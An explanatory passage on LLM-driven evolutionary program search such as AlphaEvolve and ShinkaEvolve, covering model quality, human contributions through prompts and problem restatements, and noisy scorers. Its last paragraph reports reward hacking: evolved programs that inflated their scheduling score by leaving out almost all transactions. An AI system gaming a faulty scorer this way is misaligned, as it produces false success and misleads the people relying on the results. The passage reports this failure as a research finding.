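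How much a system gains by building on earlier work depends on how good its language model is. Suppose that a solution needs ten separate improvements, and the model has an 80 per cent chance of getting each one right in any attempt. Starting from scratch, it gets all ten at once about 11 per cent of the time, so it needs about nine attempts on average. Adding the improvements one by one takes 12.5 attempts on average, and if each uses six times the resources of an attempt from scratch, the total is equivalent to 75 attempts from scratch. A weaker model with a 30 per cent chance at each improvement would need about 169,000 attempts from scratch on average, while adding the improvements one by one would use the resources of only 200.

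The better the model, the less it needs to accumulate small successes, at least on a problem of fixed difficulty. The model's rewrites in AlphaEvolve are also far from blind, because they come largely from what it learned by gradient descent on an enormous amount of human code and mathematics.

People also contribute a good deal directly. When Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on circle packing, it found the best bound in all three runs with its usual expert hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. On another problem, the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve and all the methods they tested had lowered the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482 with the same budget. Restating the problem lowered the bound about twenty times as much as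 the search had. An AGI would have to find such restatements itself, and no evolving program did so in these experiments.

The scorer matters just as much, and a noisy one can undo the benefits of selection. Gideoni and colleagues studied systems that, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, evolve designs for AI agents. These agents answered questions from a mathematics competition. The usual tests are so small that luck can decide which design wins. On new questions, all the evolved designs did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

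Evolution can also spread programs that exploit a faulty scorer. In one of Oved and colleagues' tasks, a program had to schedule 300 transactions efficiently. The best program appeared to be five times as good as anything from random sampling, but it had scheduled only three transactions and ignored the rest. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used this trick, because the loop kept choosing such programs as parents. Once the researchers disqualified schedules that left transactions out, that evolutionary method's advantage over random sampling fell to 2 per cent.
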